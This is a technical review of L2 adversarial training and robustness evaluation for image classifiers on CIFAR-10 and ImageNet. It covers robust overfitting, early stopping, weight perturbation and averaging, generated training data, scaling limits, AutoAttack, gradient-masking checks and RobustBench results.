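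The table gives their L2 results in percent under PGD, with seven attack steps on ImageNet and ten on the other datasets. Except on ImageNet, the network is a PreActResNet-18 with training and test budgets of 128/255 (about 0.5). The peak is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and the final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and training | Robust accuracy at the peak | At the end | Clean accuracy at the peak | At the end |
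|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, single step | 70.8 | 68.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 37.0 | 5.2 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

Overfitting usually reduces robust accuracy less at this L2 budget than at the usual L∞ budget. On SVHN, the same network lost 6.6 points at L∞ 8/255 but only 1.2 at the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows much shorter perturbations, so training is closer to standard training, which hardly overfits. CIFAR-100 loses more than CIFAR-10, perhaps because it has only a tenth as many images per class. Tracking clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, since on CIFAR-10 and SVHN clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls.

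The ImageNet run continued training MadryLab's L2 network at a lower learning rate. The paper gives three budgets for this run, but 3.0 is the most plausible because MadryLab used that budget both to train the network and to measure its 35.1% robust accuracy.

In the single-step row, L2 training at about 0.5 with a random start still had 68.4% accuracy under PGD after 200 epochs, so it did not collapse. This result helps with a question that the experiments in the third section left open. For L∞, Rice and colleagues had to shorten the step from 10/255 to 7/255 to prevent a collapse. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this kind of collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, while robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, under the same attack that training used.

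Rice and colleagues also trained TRADES at this L2 budget and got only 46.4% at the peak. They had found no published L2 settings for it and reused their attack settings from worst-case training. Gowal and colleagues later reached 74.5% with TRADES and a much larger network, so the low figure was probably due more to the settings than to the loss.

### What early stopping explains

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this adds 2.7 points of robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 128/255. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, it raised the robust accuracy of a wide ResNet from 48.6% to 56.8%, which changed how people interpreted earlier comparisons between losses.

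Rice and colleagues stopped worst-case training early and reached 57.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over Mądry and colleagues' network therefore came from the choice of checkpoint.

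Choosing a checkpoint on the test images slightly overstates robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 training images and stopped at the best robust accuracy on those. For a PreActResNet-18 at L∞ 8/255, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set itself. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't remove the decline in robust accuracy late in training, and their peaks were lower. Two common data augmentations, cutting out patches and blending pairs of images, ended at about 51% without early stopping.

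### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Early stopping ends training while the network is still learning to resist attacks on its training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measured this for a PreActResNet-18 at L∞ 8/255. After full training, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. Early stopping closed most of the gap but left robust accuracy on the training images at about 60%.

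The same paper found that the gap grows as the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights, in L2 as well as L∞ training. Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) therefore attacks the weights along with the images:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l.

Each image gets its own perturbation δ, but the whole batch shares the weight perturbation v. The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer because absolute sizes mean little: multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves a network with rectified units unchanged. For each batch, the program does the following:

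1. Find δ for each image with PGD.
2. Take one normalised gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss, and scale it to the allowed size. This gives v.
3. Compute the weight gradient at θ + v, take the usual training step, and subtract v again.

In the linear example at ε = 0.5, γ = 0.01 allows a weight change of length 0.05. The most damaging change raises the worst-case loss from 0.474 to 0.480, and training then reduces this higher loss. Finding the weight change adds one forward and one backward pass, which raises the computation for ten-step training from 11 to 12 times that of ordinary training.

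The L2 evidence for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is one final result, from a WideResNet-34-10 that had 88.5% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack at radius 128/255. MadryLab's ResNet-50 had 90.8% and 69.2%, but the networks differ in size and design, so AWP may not account for the whole difference. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations raised the peak robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it.

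Weight averaging is cheaper. The program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update sets

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

The averaged copy classifies the test images. With τ = 0.9975 and batches of 512, it mostly reflects the last 400 updates, or about four passes through CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 at L∞ 8/255 from 50.8% to 52.3%. It also kept accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes the exact stopping point less important. But the influence of older weights gradually fades, so the averaged copy eventually overfits too. Gowal and colleagues suspect that averaging and AWP do much the same thing, in which case their gains would not simply add up.

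The exact strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, matters little within a suitable range. In the same L∞ setting, values from 0.0001 to 0.001 gave between 50.4% and 50.8% robust accuracy, compared with 45.7% without weight decay and 47.6% at 0.005. Replacing the usual rectified units with SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies each value by its sigmoid, added 0.6 points. Other smooth functions did no better than rectified units, and one of them, ELU, lost 1.6 points.

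Gowal and colleagues didn't repeat these ablations for L2. Their network with 74.5% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 128/255 combined TRADES, averaging, SiLU and a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.3 points higher than that of MadryLab's ResNet-50, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

### Three losses under one recipe

Gowal and colleagues compared worst-case training, TRADES and MART (see the fifth section) using the same schedule, ten-step search and early stopping on held-out images for all three losses. The table adds their results under PGD and with 500,000 extra images. All figures are again percentages for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255. The strong attacks are MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class in turn, and two parts of AutoAttack.

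| Loss | Clean | 40-step PGD | Strong attacks | Clean, extra images | Strong attacks, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | 84.9 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 90.9 | 58.4 |
| TRADES | 82.7 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 88.4 | 59.5 |
| MART | 80.5 | – | 51.9 | 90.5 | 58.3 |

They concluded that TRADES is better than worst-case training even with early stopping, contrary to Rice and colleagues. The choice of attack explains most of the disagreement. The two losses perform equally under PGD, which Rice and colleagues used, but TRADES leads by 1.1 points under the strong attacks. That lead is almost five times the standard deviation of 0.23 points across ten runs of worst-case training. PGD overestimates the robustness of both networks, especially the one trained with the worst-case loss.

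The comparisons also differ in design, since Rice and colleagues compared their own early-stopped network with a published result, while Gowal and colleagues trained all the networks they compared. AutoAttack results for released networks fit Gowal and colleagues' account. Rice and colleagues' WideResNet-34-20 has 53.4% robust accuracy, barely more than the 53.1% of the original TRADES network, although it is twice as wide.

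So both papers are largely right. At this L∞ budget, early stopping adds about eight points of robust accuracy, while the choice between these two losses changes it by about one point, less than weight averaging gained. TRADES also had two points less clean accuracy. No comparison this careful exists for L2, where early stopping helps less and the losses could rank differently.

### Extra images

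If robust overfitting comes from a shortage of data, more images should prevent it. The first large source of extra images was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. As in the self-training described in the fourth section, a classifier labels the pictures, and training uses those most likely to belong to a CIFAR-10 class. With 500,000 of these images, Gowal and colleagues' largest network at L2 128/255 improved from 74.5% to 80.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and from 90.9% to 94.7% on clean images, although the learning-rate schedule and batch size also changed.

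The relevance of the extra images matters as well as their number. In L∞ tests on the smaller network, robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 extra images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell to 58.9% with a million, as the larger selection included images that fitted the classes less well.

A generator can supply new images without an outside collection. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They also revived CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and which earlier studies had rejected. CutMix doesn't raise peak robust accuracy by itself, but it prevents the decline later in training, so weight averaging has a long run of good checkpoints to combine. At L∞ 8/255, CutMix with averaging raised robust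 accuracy from 57.1% to 60.1%, generated images raised it to 63.6%, and both together raised it to 64.2%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later version of the augmentation work, reports nearly the same gain without generated images.

The combination reached 80.4% at L2 128/255, compared with 74.5% for Gowal and colleagues' network of the same size. Generated images were therefore about as useful as half a million real ones.

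In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same procedure but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 128/255. The top row is from Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, older generator, 800 epochs | 91.8 / 78.7 | 92.4 / 80.4 |
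| 1 million, EDM, 400 epochs | 93.8 / 80.0 | 94.5 / 81.2 |
| 50 million, EDM, 1,600 or 2,000 epochs | 95.2 / 83.6 | 95.5 / 84.9 |

Better images helped even with half as many epochs. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added about 3.7 points of robust accuracy for each network, but batch size and training time grew too. L∞ experiments on the smaller network separate these effects. With training fixed at 400 epochs, going from 1 million to 50 million images raised robust accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.5%. With 20 million images and larger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.7% to 67.3%. A huge dataset probably helps mainly by letting the network train longer without overfitting.

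Far fewer generated images are enough to stop the overfitting itself. In the same L∞ setting, accuracy under AutoAttack fell between the best checkpoint and the end of training, from 54.4% to 45.3% without generated images and from 58.9% to 53.4% with 100,000. With 500,000, it stayed at 62.8%. CutMix no longer helped once a million generated images were available.

Poor generated images are much less useful. The usual quality measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of generator steps from 20 to five, the FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5 and L∞ robust accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 57.8%.

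### Larger networks and the limits of scale

Larger networks also overfit, but their peak robust accuracy is higher. The larger network in the table above has over seven times as many weights as the smaller one, and its L2 robust accuracy is 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. The reported time per epoch implies that the best version of the smaller network took about 370 GPU-hours to train and the best version of the larger one about 2,600. For the same training time, adding depth may help more than adding width. Two of Gowal and colleagues' L∞ networks took equally long to train, and the one with 46 layers was a point more robust than a wider one with 28.

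Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, all with TRADES at L∞ 8/255, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The remaining constants come from the fit, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and dataset.

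With good images, the fit implies that network size N and number of training images D should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much computation, each should be about three times as large. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' largest network, with 267 million weights, was too big for its training data. It reached 70.7% under AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255, while a network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, reached 71.6%. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%. A network half the size given by the fit needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

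The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²² for all the experiments in the study. To find the source of the limit, three of the researchers classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so the perturbation had changed the true class, a problem described in the second section.

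Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the two estimates may agree partly by luck. The ceiling also applies only to L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 limits perturbations to a much shorter length, so fewer images should change class and the L2 ceiling is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

Later studies add little about L2 attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that certified networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 also improve with generated data, but that the gains stop unless the network grows. It found no such limit for randomized smoothing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. However, its attacks are random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, and a network that resists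 all of these can still fail against a gradient attack.

### A starting recipe for CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5

The table gives two complete sets of values for a training budget of 128/255. The set for training without generated images comes from Rice and colleagues, and the set for training with generated images comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Setting | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
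| Network | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 with SiLU |
| Loss | worst-case | TRADES, β = 5 |
| Search | ten steps of 15/255 | ten steps of 32/255 |
| Batch | 128 | 512, with 3 original images for every 7 generated |
| Epochs of 50,000 images | 200 | 400 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 | 0.2 at first, then a cosine decline |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight averaging | none | τ = 0.995 |
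| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Held-out images | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Clean accuracy | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Robust accuracy at L2 128/255 | 71.6%, ten-step PGD | 80.0%, AutoAttack |

Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The generated images are the best-scoring million out of five million. Producing them takes about 11 hours on four A100 graphics cards, and training then takes roughly a day on the same cards. When generated images aren't available, weight averaging is a recommended addition to the simpler recipe. Gowal and colleagues got their best results with a decay rate of τ = 0.9975, though they tuned it for L∞.

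Both recipes need a robust accuracy curve on held-out images, measured with PGD after every epoch, and a similar curve on a sample of training images. These symptoms call for a change:

- Held-out robust accuracy falls while training robust accuracy rises. Keep the earlier checkpoint, then add generated images, or AWP if there are none.
- The best checkpoint is at the very end and the curve is still rising. Train for longer, and try a larger network if that stops helping.
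- Robust accuracy is low on the training images too. Check that weight decay isn't far above 0.0005, then increase the size of the network.
- Clean accuracy is too low for the application. Reduce β from 5 to 3, which in Wang and colleagues' L∞ tests gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and cost 0.3 points under AutoAttack.
- Accuracy under AutoAttack is far below accuracy under PGD. Use more search steps during training before changing anything else. In Gowal and colleagues' L∞ tests, going from four steps to ten raised robust accuracy under strong attacks from 47.9% to 50.8%.

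## Measuring L2 robustness and comparing trained models

PGD is fast enough to run after every epoch, but it is too weak to use for a final score. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so one network can look more robust than another just because it was tested with a weaker attack.

### Setting up the test

An evaluation starts by fixing the norm, the test budget and the pixel scale. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is an L2 budget of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, with any standardisation done inside the network. The next step is to measure clean accuracy. If it differs from the published figure, the preprocessing is probably wrong, which would make the attack results wrong too. The step after the attack is to recompute the L2 length of every perturbation and check that every pixel is still between 0 and 1.

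Robust accuracy is best measured on the whole test set, if possible. At a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.4 points with 1,000. Testing two networks on the same images usually makes the estimate of their difference more precise, but 1,000 images are still too few to reliably distinguish networks whose robust accuracies are one point apart.

### AutoAttack

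Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning:

1. APGD-CE maximises the cross-entropy, like ordinary PGD, but adjusts its own step size.
2. APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
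3. FAB-T looks for the nearest misclassified point, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. In the usual implementation, each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Testing an image that survives all four therefore takes at least 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further forward passes.

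APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the diameter of the ball. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move. The algorithm checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

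The other change concerns the scale of the logits. Multiplying the weights of the linear classifier from the first section by 50 leaves every answer unchanged but raises the score at x from 3 to 150. The probability of the wrong class is then about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient becomes zero as well, and PGD can't move. Croce and Hein's Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing by another gap between logits:

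−( z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 4 and 1, the correct class first, the DLR loss is −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it at −0.25, while the cross-entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.00005. APGD-T uses a version that compares the correct class with one chosen rival and needs at least four classes.

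In L∞ tests, the attack's loss matters more than its step size. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy, 54.0% with APGD on cross-entropy and 48.5% with APGD on DLR. On the networks trained for L2 robustness, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses.

### What weaker tests missed

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The table shows some of their results, in percent. All the networks except the last are for CIFAR-10.

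| Network | Test budget | Reported | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | L∞ 8/255 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.44 |
| MMA | L2 0.5 | 66.18 | 66.21 | 66.09 |
| DDN | L2 0.5 | 67.6 | 66.59 | 66.44 |
| MadryLab, ResNet-50 | L2 0.5 | 70.11 | 69.62 | 69.24 |
| Rice and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | L2 0.5 | 71.6 | 68.58 | 67.68 |
| MadryLab, ResNet-50, ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 35.09 | 31.5 | 28.3 |

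MMA lost 5.7 points in the L∞ test but only 0.1 in the L2 test. Its L∞ network may have been harder for cross-entropy attacks to fool because it is unusually confident. In a later comparison of L∞ networks, this was the only robust network whose confidence exceeded its accuracy. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 is also probably easier to search, since an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains perturbations more than three times as long.

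DDN's reported score was already based on three strong attacks, so AutoAttack found few additional adversarial examples. Rice and colleagues had used only ten PGD steps, and their network's accuracy fell by 3.9 points under AutoAttack. Their network therefore ranks below MadryLab's ResNet-50, although they had reported a higher accuracy than MadryLab.

The ImageNet result is a reason not to trust PGD at larger L2 budgets. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 6.8 points lower than PGD did, although some of the difference may come from the sample, since Croce and Hein used 1,000 images on which clean accuracy was 55.3% instead of 57.9%. The AutoAttack figure reduces this network's lead over the certified accuracy of the smoothed ResNet-50 in the eighth section from 15 points to about 8.

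### Accuracy at every budget

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a run of AutoAttack gives it at only one. For example, if the shortest perturbations the minimum-norm attack finds for five images have lengths of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.2, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0.

DDN, ALMA and FAB can all produce such a curve, and running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each input makes it more accurate. FAB-T alone came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack score on all six L2 networks that Croce and Hein tested. AutoAttack is still worth running at the main test budget and at one larger budget. If accuracy under AutoAttack is clearly below the curve at either budget, the minimum-norm attack is missing errors.

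The curve matters because models can rank differently at different test budgets. Among MadryLab's ResNet-50s in the second section, the model trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 beats the one trained at 1.0 when both are tested at 0.5, but not when both are tested at 1.0. By linear interpolation, their curves cross at about 0.55, so a test budget slightly larger than 0.5 would have reversed the order.

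The large-budget end of the curve is a useful check on the attack. No CIFAR-10 image is further than 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7 from a uniform mid-grey image. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the network can't classify more than 10% of them correctly. If measured accuracy at that budget is above 10%, the attack has failed.

### Checking for gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they lead attacks away from the perturbations that would fool it. Several tests can reveal this:

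- Increase the number of steps and random restarts. Accuracy should level off, and a continuing fall means that the original attack was too weak.
- Change the loss, or rescale the logits before computing the cross-entropy, which exposed GAIRAT in the seventh section.
- Run a gradient-free attack. It should find fewer errors than a gradient attack.
- Transfer perturbations from another network. They should also do less damage than a direct attack.

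None of these attacks is enough alone. Among the L∞ networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, one by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-T. On another, by Xiao and colleagues, FAB-T failed on every image and Square Attack did better than either version of APGD. APGD-T was the most reliable single attack. The accuracy it left was never more than 12 percentage points above the best result of the four, while each of the other three left accuracy at least 59 points above that result on some network.

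The Xiao network also exposed a limit of AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reran Square Attack on it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. This warning should flag failures like the unstable TRADES runs in the fourth section.

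When the warning appears, or when a defence does something unusual, the next step is an adaptive attack, which a person designs for that network. For a defence with an added module, such as A3, an attacker could compute the perturbations with the module switched off and test them with it switched on. An ordinary network trained with TRADES or MMA gives an attacker less to adapt to, but other attacks can still be stronger than AutoAttack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues, which handles the terms of the loss separately, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

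### Networks with random answers

Some defences add randomness when they classify an image, so the same input can get different answers. This makes the definition of robust accuracy unclear. For example, if a network classifies an image correctly with probability 0.9 on each draw, its expected accuracy on that image is 90%, a majority vote over many draws would almost always be right, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 12%.

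Randomness also adds noise to the gradients. Croce and Hein therefore average 20 gradients at each APGD step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 draws. They leave out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct classification. In their L∞ tests, this version lowered the reported accuracy of seven out of nine randomised defences by more than ten points, in one case from 52.8% to 26.3%.

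Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it are especially hard to test. Talluri cites work by Kassis and colleagues in which the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attack computed gradients correctly through the diffusion steps and drew enough random samples. Randomised smoothing differs because its guarantee comes from a proof.

Accuracy under a single attack can overstate robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network built from coupled oscillators with random starting states and trained without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 86.8%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it kept 82.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD with five restarts and gradients averaged over five draws, apparently better than most adversarially trained networks. But perturbations transferred from a ResNet-50 reduced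 its accuracy to 78.5%.

An attack that never used the network's own gradients therefore lowered accuracy more than one that did. The same happened in the L∞ test at 8/255, where accuracy was 76.6% under the randomised AutoAttack and 70.6% under transferred perturbations. Square Attack had not revealed this weakness, since it left accuracy at 81.8%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their results further. The L2 figure of 78.5% is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and it isn't comparable with AutoAttack scores for deterministic networks.

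### The RobustBench networks

The RobustBench leaderboard mostly avoids these difficulties by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. For each network, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, not only AutoAttack.

The table shows 17 of the 20 robust networks that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, with accuracies as percentages. "Extra" means additional real photographs. Augustin and colleagues combine worst-case training with a loss that keeps confidence low around images from outside the ten classes.

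| Objective | Network and source | Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | ResNet-50, MadryLab | original | 90.83 | 69.24 |
| Worst-case | PreActResNet-18, Rice and colleagues | original | 88.67 | 67.68 |
| DDN | WideResNet-28-10, Rony and colleagues | original | 89.05 | 66.44 |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4, Ding and colleagues | original | 88.02 | 66.09 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | original | 88.51 | 73.66 |
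| Worst-case, low confidence elsewhere | ResNet-50, Augustin and colleagues | original and out-of-class | 91.08 | 72.91 |
| Same | WideResNet-34-10, Augustin and colleagues | original and out-of-class | 92.23 | 76.25 |
| Same | WideResNet-34-10, Augustin and colleagues | also extra | 93.96 | 78.79 |
| HAT | PreActResNet-18, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | generated | 90.57 | 76.15 |
| TRADES | PreActResNet-18, Rebuffi and colleagues | generated | 90.33 | 75.86 |
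| TRADES | WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues | generated | 91.79 | 78.80 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-28-10, Wang and colleagues | generated | 95.16 | 83.68 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | original | 90.90 | 74.50 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | extra | 94.74 | 80.53 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | generated | 92.41 | 80.42 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | extra | 95.74 | 82.32 |
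| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | generated | 95.54 | 84.97 |

TRADES holds the top places, but it was also used with the largest networks and the most data, so this comparison does not rank the losses. The five WideResNet-70-16 networks share a loss and an architecture, yet their robust accuracy ranges from 74.5% to 85.0%. DDN and Wang and colleagues' smaller network share an architecture but differ by 17 points in robust accuracy. Their losses differ, but so do their use of 50 million generated images, length of training and weight averaging.

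The comparison between HAT and Rebuffi and colleagues' TRADES network is the closest to a controlled one, because both use a PreActResNet-18 and images from the same type of generator. HAT leads by 0.24 points in clean accuracy and 0.29 points in robust accuracy. The standard error of each robust accuracy is about 0.4 points, so the lead in robust accuracy could easily be due to chance. The training setups also differ, because only Rebuffi and colleagues used CutMix.

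In the corresponding L∞ comparison at 8/255, HAT has 86.9% clean accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy, while the TRADES network has 83.5% and 56.7%. HAT's advantage in clean accuracy is 3.4 points here but almost disappears in the L2 comparison. HAT is designed to reduce unnecessarily large margins, so this difference is plausible if training at the smaller L2 budget creates fewer of them.

Among the networks trained only on the original images, Rice and colleagues' network has 1.2 points more robust accuracy than the DDN network, with about a third as many weights and 0.4 points less clean accuracy. This agrees with the results in the sixth section, which give no sign that DDN training beats L2 PGD on CIFAR-10. The MMA network comes within 0.4 points of the DDN network's robust accuracy with about a sixth of the weights. However, DDN training used a budget of 1.0 and MMA training used a cap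 of 1.0, so a test at 0.5 doesn't measure what either gains at larger budgets.

The leaderboard also includes MeanSparse, which alters a network after training instead of changing the training loss. Its L2 entry has the same architecture as Wang and colleagues' best network and almost the same clean accuracy. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 84.33%, slightly below theirs, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 87.28% for the same entry. *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores, whereas RobustBench lists the lowest known figure, so the difference probably comes from a stronger attack. If so, the alteration mainly made AutoAttack less effective.

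The L2 list is also ageing. Bunzel notes that the newest network anywhere on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Most robustness papers report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not that of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel collected these figures for 186 RobustBench networks in July 2026. The 20 CIFAR-10 networks for L2 0.5 had an average clean accuracy of 91.8%, 3.5 points below ordinary networks matched by architecture. For L∞ 8/255, the average gap was 7.6 points. The L2 networks were 7.7 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

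Many of the matches are approximate because Bunzel used a related network as a proxy when no published figure existed for an ordinary network of the same architecture. Only nine of the 20 L2 networks have direct matches, and their average gap is 4.0 points, compared with about 3.1 for the other eleven.

The proxy used as a reference for the WideResNet-70-16 networks can mislead. It is an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, with about a seventh as many weights and 95.34% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' largest network is 0.2 points more accurate than this reference, but 0.5 points less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller and reaches 96.0%. Because the comparison lacks an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, we can't tell from these figures whether adversarial training reduced the network's clean accuracy.

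A proxy baseline can also exaggerate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. MMA's gap of 8.0 points implies a reference accuracy of 96.0%, the figure for a much wider network. Ding and colleagues' own normally trained WideResNet-28-4 reached 94.9%, which makes the gap 6.9 points.

Even comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture controls only for architecture. MadryLab's robust ResNet-50 appears to lose 2.8 points of accuracy relative to the roughly 93.6% that Bunzel's averages imply for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it loses 4.4 points relative to MadryLab's own ordinary ResNet-50, which reached 95.3%.

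The average also mixes networks with very different training data. Of the direct matches, DDN's network and Rice and colleagues' network used only the original images, and they are 7.0 and 6.4 points behind. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 used 50 million generated images and is 0.8 points behind an ordinary network trained without them. The extra data could have helped the ordinary network too, so the true gap may be larger.

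Training an ordinary network with the same architecture, images and augmentation, and tuning its schedule separately, gives a more reliable figure for a new application. This adds little to the compute needed for adversarial training.
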